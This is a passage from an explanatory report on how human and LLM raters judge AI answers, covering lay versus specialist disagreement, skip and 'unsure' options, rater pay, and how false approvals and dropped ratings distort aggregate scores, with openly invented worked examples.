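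Helpfulness ratings are even less useful for spotting the problem. The researchers told the model to reply to each post once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once without a role. Across all of the about 9,000 replies, those written as a friend endorsed more and reframed less than those written as a therapist. Lay raters scored the friend replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist replies 2.78, a difference too small to matter. The raters may well have been right that both felt helpful, but a developer who had collected only those scores would conclude that the two versions were interchangeable.

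### When specialists and lay people rank systems differently

If lay people overrated every model by the same amount, their scores would be too high, but the best model would still come first. This can be tested in machine translation, where researchers have long compared ratings from professional translators with those from *crowd workers*, people who do small paid tasks online.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The translations came from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The Chinese to English set included eight machine systems and two human translations. Crowd workers ranked the machine system THUNLP first and the human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second,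 and THUNLP seventh.

The crowd workers' average scores ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, so tiny differences decided their ranking. The professionals scored the machine systems at about 4 and the human translations at about 4.3. The crowd workers scored both more generously, especially the machine systems, and this hid the gap between machine and human translations. The crowd's ranking was also noisier because each passage got one rating from the crowd and three from professionals.

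From English to German, crowd workers and professionals agreed on the top two translations, both by humans. Professionals ranked a third human translation, which linguists had reworded to be less literal, third and ahead of every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the original. Raters who aren't confident in both languages can match individual words more easily than they can compare the meaning.

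The professionals' ranking has some independent support. A separate group of professional translators marked every error they found and graded its severity, and the totals produced nearly the same order. WMT's official scores differed from this order even more than the crowd workers' did, but they are a poorer test of expertise because of how WMT collected them. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese text, and for English to German, it used researchers and translators.

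The systems are now outdated, but the result suggests why the choice of raters may matter more as models improve. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites an earlier finding by Castilho and colleagues that crowd workers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do. Both groups will penalise a system whose errors are mostly obvious, but once its errors are mostly subtle, the crowd's scores level off near the top of the scale, much as they did here.

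There is less evidence from law. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers. The model's advice was also harder to read, averaging 72 on an index of text complexity, compared with 57 for the lawyers' advice. The paper suggests that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

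But no lawyers rated the same advice, so the participants may have preferred it because it was better. The lawyers who wrote advice were also using an unfamiliar format, since they don't normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of an exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal, used legal examiners but no lay raters. The examiners found many weaknesses in AI-written answers that an LLM judge overlooked. Neither study measures how many legal errors a lay rater would approve and a lawyer would catch.

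### Disagreement among specialists

Specialists also disagree with one another, so their ratings can't automatically be treated as correct. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, Weber, Noll and colleagues (2025) asked physicians in internal medicine or lung medicine to rate answers to 103 patients' questions about rare lung diseases. Every score had a written definition. For correctness, a 3 meant several mistakes or omissions that were not critical, and a 2 meant mistakes that substantially compromised medical quality. Among the four physicians who finished, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.728 for correctness, which the researchers describe as moderate. It was lower for comprehensibility (0.629), perhaps because physicians have to guess what a patient will understand.

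On average, these physicians rated GPT-4's answers 4.24 for correctness and those of the doctors who had originally answered the patients 3.70. In Hannover, the physicians' answers had won almost every time. The two results are compatible, since Weber and colleagues used a stronger model, gave it documents about the diseases and tested it on questions from patients, while the Hannover questions came from hospital doctors. Knowing the source may also have contributed, because Weber's raters were not told until afterwards that AI was involved, while the Hannover evaluators recognised the AI's answers nearly every time.

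Specialists disagree much more on some cases than on others. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two who worked on climate change as a security issue and three who worked on the World Bank. Each labelled 20 texts from their own area by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech presented climate change as a threat to security. Thirteen language models had mostly agreed on how to label ten of the texts and had been divided on the other ten.

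Two specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the easier texts and 60% of the time on the harder ones, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The three doctoral students, who were not specialists in these areas, showed exactly the same drop. Crowd workers agreed 60% of the time on the easier texts and 66% on the harder ones, so the specialists were more consistent than the crowd only on the easier texts. These percentages come from very few people and texts, and the small rise among crowd workers may be due to chance.

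Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the harder texts are ambiguous, and that expertise doesn't remove the ambiguity. Some of the ambiguity came from the question rather than the text. When the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the instructions for a different concept, agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

Political texts are a good model for only some AI answers. Two pharmacists who disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin can look it up. But whether an answer gives enough warning is more like whether a speech is about security. Careful specialists may never agree, and a single gold label would then hide a real difference of opinion.

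In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements about supportive conversations and mostly agreed. The paper treats their remaining disagreements as reasonable, so it uses their median rating as a reference rather than as the truth. It compares how close other raters come to that median with how close the experts come to each other.

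Specialists can also differ because each notices something the others missed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessing the same research papers on microbes and cancer generally named different, complementary limitations. Such experts would score poorly on an agreement statistic, although their combined lists would tell a reader more about each paper than any one list.

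Raters also differ in severity. Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators mark errors, with similar workloads and the same number of passages from each system. From Chinese to English, the strictest translator gave an average of 6.27 error points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50. A comparison would be unreliable if the strict translator rated one system and the lenient translator rated another. They avoided this problem by having each translator rate all ten versions of the documents assigned to them.

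### Knowledge next to the subject

Many of the specialists who rate AI answers do so just outside their own field. A lung specialist may rarely see a particular rare disease, and an internist may never have treated it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examined ratings of long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. It compared "deep" experts, who judged reports in their own specialty, with "near" experts, who judged reports in a neighbouring one.

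In a follow-up, the near and deep experts reconsidered relevance verdicts that an LLM judge had disagreed with. After reading the model's reasons, they could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or accept the model's as a subjective but defensible alternative. Both groups kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. The near experts switched to the model's verdict significantly more often than the deep experts, who were more inclined to accept it as an alternative.

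The comparison doesn't include an independent gold label, so the model may have been right in many of these cases. But a near expert has less knowledge to test a well-argued reason against, and in this respect is closer to a lay rater. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which covered dietetics and mental health, lay people also agreed with an LLM judge more than specialists did.

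Some people labelled as specialists in a dataset may have no relevant expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether the word "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as English language experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's question about "English language" expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics. Someone who speaks English well, or teaches it, could honestly have ticked the box.

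Specialists presumably get tired too, though these studies did not measure it. Their workload can be heavy. In the study of rare lung diseases, each physician had to rate three answers to each of 103 questions on four qualities, a total of 1,236 scores within a month. Weber and colleagues invited seven physicians and left out the three who did not finish. Those three may have been tired, busy or no longer interested, and we can't tell from their dropping out whether the other four became less careful towards the end. A study could test this by giving specialists the same answers early and late in a session and comparing how many errors they caught.

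## What instructions, rating forms and pay do with a rater's doubt

Sometimes a rater notices that they can't judge an answer. Suppose someone reads Answer B, which recommends ibuprofen to a person on warfarin, and thinks, "I don't know what warfarin does, so I can't say whether this is safe." The developer would want to know that, but whether they find out depends on the rating form, the instructions, and how admitting doubt affects the rater's pay.

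| Design | What the rater can express | What reaches the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Skip option | "Give this to someone else" | No verdict from this rater, and perhaps one from the next |
| "Unsure" button | "I looked at this and can't decide" | A separate label, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" |
| Confidence scale | A verdict, and how sure the rater is of it | The verdict and a number |
| Forced choice | One verdict | The verdict, which looks the same as one from a rater who was certain |
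| Free-text note | Anything, including the reason for the doubt | A verdict, and a comment that somebody has to read |

Skipping a question and pressing "unsure" feel much the same to the rater, but they can produce different data. If nine out of ten raters press "unsure", the developer can see that the question needs a specialist. If nine skip it and the tenth, who is less careful, approves the answer, the dataset may contain only that approval. To avoid this, the developer has to store the skips too.

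A free-text note gives raters the most room to explain their doubts, but it also takes developers the most work to use. The rating goes into the average without the explanation, as with the disclaimer notes from GlobalLogic's contractors.

### "I can't tell" and "both are defensible"

Raters can also hesitate because they understand an answer well and think that more than one verdict is correct. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) trace this to instructions that are ambiguous (open to several reasonable readings) or vague (unclear about where to draw the line). In their example, raters have to say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World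 War and answer yes, and both would be right about the question as they understood it.

A rater who can't decide whether Answer B to the warfarin question is safe is missing a fact. But two cardiologists could reasonably disagree about whether Answer A is "complete" if it leaves out the warning signs of bleeding.

These doubts need different remedies. A pharmacist can settle whether Answer B is safe. Asking a third cardiologist about completeness would only add another opinion, so the developer would do better to rewrite the instructions.

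Guerdan and colleagues propose counting a model's response as correct if it matches any of the defensible verdicts. In a simulation with random data, the usual method, which accepts only one verdict per item, made models look worse than they were, and the gap grew with the share of items that had several correct verdicts. Their proposal makes sense for "Cheesehead", but if a rater's ignorance counted as a defensible reading, a model could call Answer B safe or unsafe and be marked correct either way. The paper's definition rules this out, but a form on which raters tick both boxes doesn't, because the developer can't see why they ticked them. Offering "both are defensible" and "I don't know enough to judge" as separate options would help.

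### How forced choice changes the record

When a form allows only one verdict, a rater who finds two defensible has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) works out how these forced choices affect a dataset.

Imagine that 100 cardiologists have to say whether Answer A is complete. Thirty think that only "yes" is defensible, thirty think that only "no" is, and forty would accept either. If the forty pick "no" three times out of four, perhaps because it feels safer, the dataset will contain 40 yeses and 60 noes. If they lean just as strongly towards "yes", it will contain 60 yeses and 40 noes, even though the cardiologists' opinions of the answer are the same in both cases.

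In the paper's notation, this is O = F(Eθ\*). Here θ\* gives the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would accept only "yes", only "no", or both. E accounts for lapses of attention, and F describes how often raters who accept a given set of verdicts pick each one. O is the distribution of verdicts the developer receives. Ignoring lapses, the share of yeses in the first case is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40.

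The developer can't tell from the answers alone how many raters were in doubt. A dataset with 40 yeses and 60 noes could also have come from 100 cardiologists who had no doubts at all, or from infinitely many other mixtures of doubt and certainty. Hiring ten thousand cardiologists would give a more precise estimate of the share who say yes, but it still wouldn't show how many of them were unsure.

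As an alternative, Guerdan and colleagues propose the *response set*, in which raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable. Seventy of the cardiologists would then tick "yes" and seventy would tick "no", and the developer could see that forty had ticked both. A "maybe" option would give the same information if the instructions told everyone to use it exactly when both verdicts are reasonable. Without that instruction, raters who don't know would probably choose "maybe" as well.

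To measure how much the rating form matters, the researchers looked at how developers choose an LLM judge. A developer typically has people and several candidate models rate the same items, then picks the model that agrees with people most often. But a model and a person may find the same verdicts defensible and still pick different ones. On the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model which had picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

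The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The researchers scored LLM judges on practical jobs, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many outputs have some property. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse on these jobs than judges chosen with response sets. In one comparison of fluency ratings, picking the wrong judge added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

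The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on how many raters would accept both verdicts. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated what those people would have ticked under a range of assumptions. If few of the raters who picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one, a developer could do nearly as well by comparing the whole spread of forced-choice ratings. That method fell further behind once the share reached about 20% to 30%. The simulation can't show how often real raters would accept both verdicts.

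Developers who already have a large forced-choice dataset don't need to start again. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for just 100 items to estimate how raters choose when unsure worked almost as well as having full information. This assumes that raters resolve their doubts in roughly the same way. Response sets may also take more mental effort, which would make each rating more expensive.

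### When an "unsure" button is worth paying for

A rater who doesn't know can press an "unsure" button instead of guessing, but the developer then pays for a response that contains no verdict. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, studied when the option is worth paying for.

In their model, each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly with some probability, and the majority decides. They begin with an ideal filter that accepts verdicts only from raters whose accuracy is at least T. The average accuracy of the whole crowd is μ, and η is the share of raters who reach T. Ignoring constants, the developer has to pay 1/(2μ − 1)² raters for a reliable majority without the filter and 1/((2T − 1)²η) with it.

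If one rater in five is right 80% of the time and the others are right half the time, their average accuracy is 56%, so the first expression comes to 69 and the second to 14. The constants in the full formulas narrow this gap. About 450 raters are enough to guarantee a correct majority with 95% certainty if everyone has to answer, and about 240 are enough with the filter. Both guarantees are cautious, and fewer raters would do in practice. The filter nearly halves the number of raters the developer has to pay, even though four out of five of them give no answer.

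A real form has a button instead of this filter, and raters press it according to how sure they feel. Ding and Zhou therefore have to assume that raters are honest and that more confident raters tend to be more accurate. If the confident fifth of this crowd were no more accurate than the rest, the developer would be paying five people for each verdict of ordinary quality.

Ding and Zhou tested the idea only on simulated raters, who were right 52% of the time on average. The button improved the majority's accuracy in all three crowds and saved the most where ability varied most. They also admitted only raters who had correctly answered one question with a known answer. This check adds only one question, but it is weak because a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question passes half the time.

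### Why a confidence scale may add little

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, concluded that asking raters to report their confidence doesn't improve results, at least when they can already skip questions. This is surprising, because a confidence scale can distinguish a rater who is 60% sure from one who is 95% sure.

They studied tasks that a developer splits into several yes-or-no questions. In their example, people transcribe speech in a language they don't know and have to distinguish four consonants. One question is whether the consonant is voiced, as "g" is and "k" isn't. The other is whether it is aspirated (followed by a puff of breath). Italian doesn't use aspiration, so an Italian speaker can answer the question about voicing and skip the one about aspiration. A Bengali speaker, whose language makes both distinctions,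 can answer both.

Li and Varshney then derived a formula that gives more weight in the vote to people who skip fewer questions, on the reasoning that they probably know more. The weight is μ⁻ⁿ, where μ is the crowd's average accuracy on the questions it doesn't skip and n is the number of questions the person answered. If μ is 0.8, someone who answers all three questions gets a weight of 1.95, and someone who answers only one gets 1.25.

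The formula does not use reported confidence. Confidence could still help to estimate μ, but in the simulations it worked less well overall than questions with known answers, because it was rounded. With four levels, the top one covers everything from 75% to 100% and is counted as 87.5%, so even a crowd that was always right would come out at 87.5%. More levels would help, but Li and Varshney argue that people can't distinguish more than about seven.

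This finding applies only to a rule that gives each person one weight based on how many questions they answered. According to the paper, if a developer knew exactly how likely each answer was to be right, the best rule would instead weight each answer by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that it is correct. An answer at 95% would then count about seven times as much as one at 60%. Precise and accurate confidence reports would therefore be very valuable, and the finding is pessimistic because people report their confidence so coarsely.

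The simulations also don't show how much the skip option helps by itself. Weighted voting with skips clearly beat a simple majority without them, but that comparison changed both the voting rule and the form. The simulated workers were honest and skipped the questions they weren't confident about, which real workers may not do consistently.

### What raters earn by admitting doubt

Whether raters admit doubt depends partly on pay. If "unsure" pays nothing, a rater who needs the money will guess. If it pays the same as a verdict, Ding and Zhou warn, raters may choose it every time. They describe a simple payment rule of their own and mention a "double or nothing" rule, proposed by Shah and Zhou in 2015, under which raters can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

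If a developer wants verdicts only from raters who are at least 70% sure, Ding and Zhou's rule pays 70p for "unsure", £1 for a verdict that agrees with the final majority, and nothing for any other verdict. A rater who is 55% sure would earn an average of 55p by giving a verdict, so "unsure" pays better. A rater who is 90% sure would average 90p and should give a verdict.

This works as long as the majority is usually right. Suppose a pharmacist rates Answer B alongside a crowd of people who have never heard of warfarin. She knows that the answer is dangerous and that most of the others will approve it. Under a rule meant to reward honesty, she will earn nothing for rejecting it, 70p for "unsure" and £1 for approving it.

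Ding and Zhou exclude such cases by assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time. This assumption is reasonable for many simple labelling jobs, but it fails on questions where polished wrong answers fool most people. Paying raters by how well they match gold labels would avoid the problem, but the developer would need some gold labels in the field.

Most raters work under less carefully designed arrangements. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues earned 60p for each pair of answers, so one who spent ten minutes looking up a drug interaction would have earned £3.60 an hour for that pair, far below the usual rate. Raters paid by the hour don't lose money this way, but they can fall behind if their employer counts finished tasks.

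This is consistent with what raters told The Guardian about time pressure and what they told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks beyond their training. Their testimony doesn't measure how many wrong answers got through, but it suggests that raters who stop to check an answer, or admit they don't understand a task, are often worse off for it.

### Raters who don't know when to skip

Even a well-paid, honest rater can fail to skip a question if they don't realise that they lack the knowledge to answer it. Li and Varshney remark in passing that when a crowd's accuracy is low, its members are guessing even when they believe they can answer.

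Rater 52's form had no skip option, but he would almost certainly have ignored one, because he had no idea that the warfarin mattered. Even some CheckMate participants who doubted that they could solve a problem themselves were confident enough in a wrong reply to give it the top mark.

A voting rule can make this worse. Li and Varshney's formula gives more weight to raters who skip fewer questions, which is sensible if they skip what they don't know. But a rater who never doubts himself will answer everything and get the highest weight, while a cardiologist who skips a question about skin disease will get less.

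Raters can more easily tell that they aren't doctors than that a particular medical answer is wrong. An instruction such as "skip medical questions unless you have medical training" only requires them to recognise the subject and be honest about their background. GlobalLogic's earlier rule, which named coding and maths, was similar. An instruction to skip "when you feel unsure" would have made no difference to Rater 52.

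Specific questions can also help raters notice what they don't know. Someone who has to say whether a consonant is aspirated, and has no idea what that means, immediately realises that they're missing something. Rater 52's form asked "How good is this answer?", which gave him no reason to look again at the word "warfarin". If it had asked "Does the answer take account of every drug that the person mentions?", he might have gone back to the word and wondered about it.

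### The case against letting raters skip

One decent reason to restrict skipping is to get difficult questions rated. If raters skip whatever looks difficult, the rated questions will mostly be easy, and the developer will know least about the answers most likely to be wrong.

Skipping also helps only if somebody else can take the task, and in some subjects hardly anyone can. In *Fine-grained evaluation of a domain-specific Q&A dataset* (Fonseca, Rios and colleagues, 2026), medical experts checked the accuracy and educational value of questions and answers about haemophilia that a language model had written from 92 research papers. Haemophilia affects one in every 5,000 to 10,000 boys at birth, and the researchers note that few professionals specialise in it and that those who do already have heavy workloads. A skipped question about haemophilia may therefore wait a long time, and a developer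 in a hurry may prefer a generalist's rating. But leaving the answer unrated at least shows the developer that nobody has checked it, which a generalist's rating would hide.

Raters may also skip to save effort. A long answer about tax law takes more work to rate than a short one about pasta, and if both count as one task, a rater may be tempted to claim ignorance of tax law. An employer who sees many skips can't easily tell honest raters from lazy ones. Banning skips makes lazy raters give careless ratings, which are harder to spot than skips. Instead of banning them, the employer could check whether a rater also skips questions in a subject they claim to know.

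Google's argument about feedback on style and format is a good reason not to have raters skip whole tasks, but a form can let them skip individual questions. Li and Varshney's Italian speaker answers one question about a consonant and skips the other. A rater who doesn't know about warfarin could likewise rate the layout and language of Answer B and leave the question of whether its advice is safe to a pharmacist. The pharmacist would also have less to do, because someone else would already have checked the formatting.

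## How false approvals and partial ratings enter an aggregate score

Rating an answer's layout separately from its safety only helps if the developer keeps the two ratings separate when adding up the results. Developers often want a single figure, such as the share of a model's answers that raters approved, because it makes models easier to compare. That share depends on how many answers are correct and how many wrong ones the raters approve.

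### The approval rate as a formula

Suppose that every answer is either correct or wrong, and that raters either approve it or don't. Let p be the true share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the false approval rate. Then

observed approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Correct answers contribute p·t to the observed approval, and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)·f. If raters were perfect, t would be 1 and f would be 0, so the observed approval would equal p.

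Here are three invented models. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers from each of them (t = 0.9).

| Model | Correct answers (p) | False approval rate (f) | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.70 | 82% |
| Y | 80% | 0.70 | 86% |
| Z | 50% | 0.85 | 87.5% |

Model Y makes half as many mistakes as Model X, but its approval rate is only four points higher. When two models have the same t and f, the difference between their approval rates is the difference in their accuracy multiplied by t − f. Here t − f is 0.2, so a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a four-point difference in approval. If the developer tested each model on 300 answers, gold labels would leave little doubt that Y is better, but a four-point lead in approvals could easily be due to chance.

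X and Y are ranked in the right order. But model Z, which is wrong half the time, ranks first because its wrong answers are more persuasive, and raters approve 85% of them instead of 70%. Z would rank above Y at any false approval rate above 82%.

The false approval rate f depends on the answers as well as the raters, so the same people can have a low rate for a clumsy model and a high one for a fluent model. Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of shift in a single small model as it trained.

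*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of such a reversal, with LLM judges as the raters. Two judges marked answers by two small, older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but based on the judges' approvals it scored 12.7 points lower with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other. Both 95% confidence intervals for the difference were entirely on the wrong side of zero.

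The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Their t − f values were 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. They also scored Gemma below its true accuracy, so the reversal didn't come only from generosity towards the weaker model, as it did with Model Z. The nearest human example is the crowd workers' ranking of THUNLP in the translation contest.

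### Working backwards from a score

A developer who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (observed − f) / (t − f)

For Model X, this gives (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 60%, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from LLM judges, and it works the same way for human raters. The developer has to estimate t and f from answers with gold labels, such as a sample that specialists have checked.

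The correction fails when t = f, because the observed approval then equals t whatever p is, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens with the rater who went by polish and approved 90% of both correct and wrong answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore makes a non-zero denominator a condition of its results.

The correction becomes unreliable well before t and f are equal. If the developer of Model X believes f is 0.65 instead of 0.70, the estimate rises from 60% to 68%. At 0.75, it falls to 47%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 300 answers, an approval rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and dividing by 0.2 turns this into about 22 points, even if the developer knows t and f exactly.

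Using one model's error rates to correct another model's score is also risky. Suppose the developer estimates f = 0.70 from Model Y's answers and uses it for Model Z. Z's corrected score is (0.875 − 0.70) / 0.20 = 87.5%, which happens to equal its uncorrected score, while Y's falls from 86% to its true 80%. The correction therefore widens Z's lead from 1.5 points to 7.5.

Fiedler found the same problem in the biology data. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's deficit from 12.7 to 33 points for one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 points for the other. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points for the first judge, too wide to show which model was better.

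When a rater misses most defects, the correction can be very large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share is about 50%, provided that it never flags a sound case. Under the paper's range of assumptions, the true share is between 29% and 56%. The paper presents these figures as rough illustrations because it measured the share of defect patterns the judge caught, whereas the correction requires the share of individual faulty conversation turns it caught. A report of no defects is even less informative without human data, because the system may be flawless or the judge may be unable to detect its defects.

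### What more ratings can and can't settle

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without further assumptions, a developer can't learn t and f by collecting more ratings of the same answers and studying how raters agree. They study panels of language models that answer yes-or-no questions, and they let the models' mistakes depend on one another in any way. Unless the researcher can rule out that the panel answers in the same way whether the truth is yes or no, any true share of yeses from 0% to 100% fits the data, however many answers the panel gives.

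Outside evidence about raters' accuracy helps to estimate the true share of correct answers, even if it only sets limits. Assuming that raters approve correct answers at least as often as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two rates could be equal. Suppose the developer of Model X knows that raters approve at least 90% of correct answers (t) and at most 70% of wrong ones (f). The observed approval rate of 82% then puts the true share between 40% and 91%. The low end assumes that raters approve every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones. The high end assumes that they approve 90% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

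Many developers collect several ratings per answer and take the majority verdict. Suppose three raters judge a wrong answer independently, each with a 70% chance of approving it. There is a 34.3% chance that all three approve it and a 44.1% chance that exactly two do. The majority therefore approves it about 78% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. With five raters the figure is 84%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as more are added.

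The majority also approves more of the correct answers (97% instead of 90%). Model X would now score 90% and Model Y 93%, so both scores rise and the gap between them shrinks slightly. Voting strengthens whatever most raters already tend to do, so if each rater had only a 30% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of three would reduce the false approval rate to 22%.

A stricter rule would work better for the raters who approve 70% of incorrect answers. If all three raters must approve an answer, they approve 34% of incorrect answers and 73% of correct ones. Models X and Y then score 57% and 65%. Both scores are lower than with one rater, but the difference between them is almost twice as large.

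This assumes that raters err independently. If the same confident wording misleads all three, they approve the same 70% of wrong answers, and both the majority and unanimity rules leave f at 0.70. Real raters' mistakes are probably partly correlated, because some wrong answers are much more convincing than others.

Majority voting improved accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants from the recruitment site Prolific used online research to check 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers provided the gold labels. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. In a later round with more practised raters, the figures were 82.7% and 85.8%.

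The first gain is smaller than it would be if raters made mistakes independently. In that case, if every rater had a 75% chance of being right about each sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. These raters were checking single sentences they could look up, so most of them were usually right. The study doesn't show that voting would help with answers that most raters misjudge.

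A vote count also doesn't show who voted for what. If three raters approve an answer and two reject it, for example, the count doesn't show whether the two who rejected it were pharmacists. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer point out that two approvals from reliable members of a panel are different evidence from two approvals from unreliable ones, though the count is the same. When they kept track of which of three language models had labelled a text as toxic, the range of possible values for the true share of toxic texts was about half as wide as when they used only the count.

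### A thousand answers and two hundred notes

Some raters attach a disclaimer to their verdict, and a developer has to decide how to treat those ratings. The following example is invented and uses round numbers.

A model answers 1,000 questions. Of these, 700 are general, and the model gets 630 of them right. Raters approve every correct general answer and 10% of the wrong ones, so they approve 630 + 7 = 637. The other 300 questions are specialised, and the model gets 180 of them right. Raters approve 90% of the correct specialised answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so they approve 162 + 84 = 246.

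The true share of correct answers is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. On 200 of the specialised answers, raters add a note saying that they don't know the field. They approve 164 of these 200 anyway, the same 82% as for the specialised answers overall. The developer now has several ways to compute the score:

| What the developer does with the 200 noted ratings | Approvals | Answers counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
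| Counts them like any others | 883 | 1,000 | 88.3% |
| Drops them | 719 | 800 | 89.9% |
| Counts them as failures | 719 | 1,000 | 71.9% |
| Treats them as unknown | 719 to 919 | 1,000 | 71.9% to 91.9% |

Counting the noted ratings in full overstates the model's accuracy by more than seven points. Almost all of the excess comes from the 84 wrong specialised answers that raters approved. The specialised questions make up less than a third of the set, so their high false approval rate is easy to miss in the total.

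Dropping the noted ratings raises the score further, even though it seems more careful. It removes 200 of the hardest questions and none of the general ones, which leaves an easier test. If the notes are spread evenly over correct and wrong specialised answers, 690 of the remaining 800 answers are correct, or 86%. The score of 89.9% is therefore too high even for the easier test, and much too high for the original.

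Dropping ratings can also change which of two models ranks first. A second model might do equally well on the general questions and get 240 of the 300 specialised ones right. With the same error rates, raters would approve 258 of its specialised answers. If it writes in plainer language and raters therefore add no notes, none of its ratings are dropped and it scores 89.5%. This is just below the first model's 89.9%, although the second model's true accuracy is 87% and the first's is 81%.

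If the developer treats the noted ratings as unknown, the score becomes a range, from the score if all 200 noted answers are wrong to the score if all are right. The range includes the true 81% in this case, but it could have missed it, because the developer still trusts the other 800 ratings. Those include 7 false approvals of general answers and 28 of specialised answers without notes, but only 6 rejections of correct answers. If all 200 noted answers had been wrong, the true share of correct answers would have been 69%, which is below the bottom of the range.

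If the developer corrects for false approvals using t and f measured only on general questions, where gold labels are easier to get, the total in this example comes to (0.883 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 87%, still six points too high. Correcting the specialised answers separately, with their own error rates, gives the correct figure of 60% for them, though with the large margin of error described above.

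### Why the gaps aren't random

If the developer drops the 200 answers that have raters' notes, the expected score can change, because raters add notes when a subject is difficult for them, and a model often makes more mistakes on those subjects too. Dropping the 200 answers would leave the expected score unchanged if they had been picked at random from all 1,000.

The wording of an answer probably also affects whether raters add a note. Answer A to the warfarin question warns of an interaction between two drugs, which could remind a rater that they lack the expertise to judge it. Answer B gives a familiar dose and recommends taking it with food, so the rater feels more comfortable. If raters add more notes to answers like A, dropping the noted ratings removes ratings of good advice from the score and keeps ratings of dangerous advice, including Rater 52's approval of Answer B.

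Raters also differ in how often they note that they could not verify part of an answer. A careful generalist may write twenty such notes in a day, while a colleague who knows just as little writes none. A developer who drops every rating with such a note therefore relies more on the colleague's ratings.

Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For instance, customers with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave reviews. Researchers still often drop incomplete records. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals report missing data, and that about 70% of those drop observations because of it.

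The range in the example is a *worst-case bound*, which requires no assumption about why the ratings are missing. For scores from 1 to 5, the developer fills every gap with a 1 to get the lowest possible mean and with a 5 to get the highest. If 20% of scores are missing and the rest average 4.2, the overall mean is between 3.56 and 4.36. The width of the range is four points times the missing share, so collecting more ratings narrows it only if the missing share falls.

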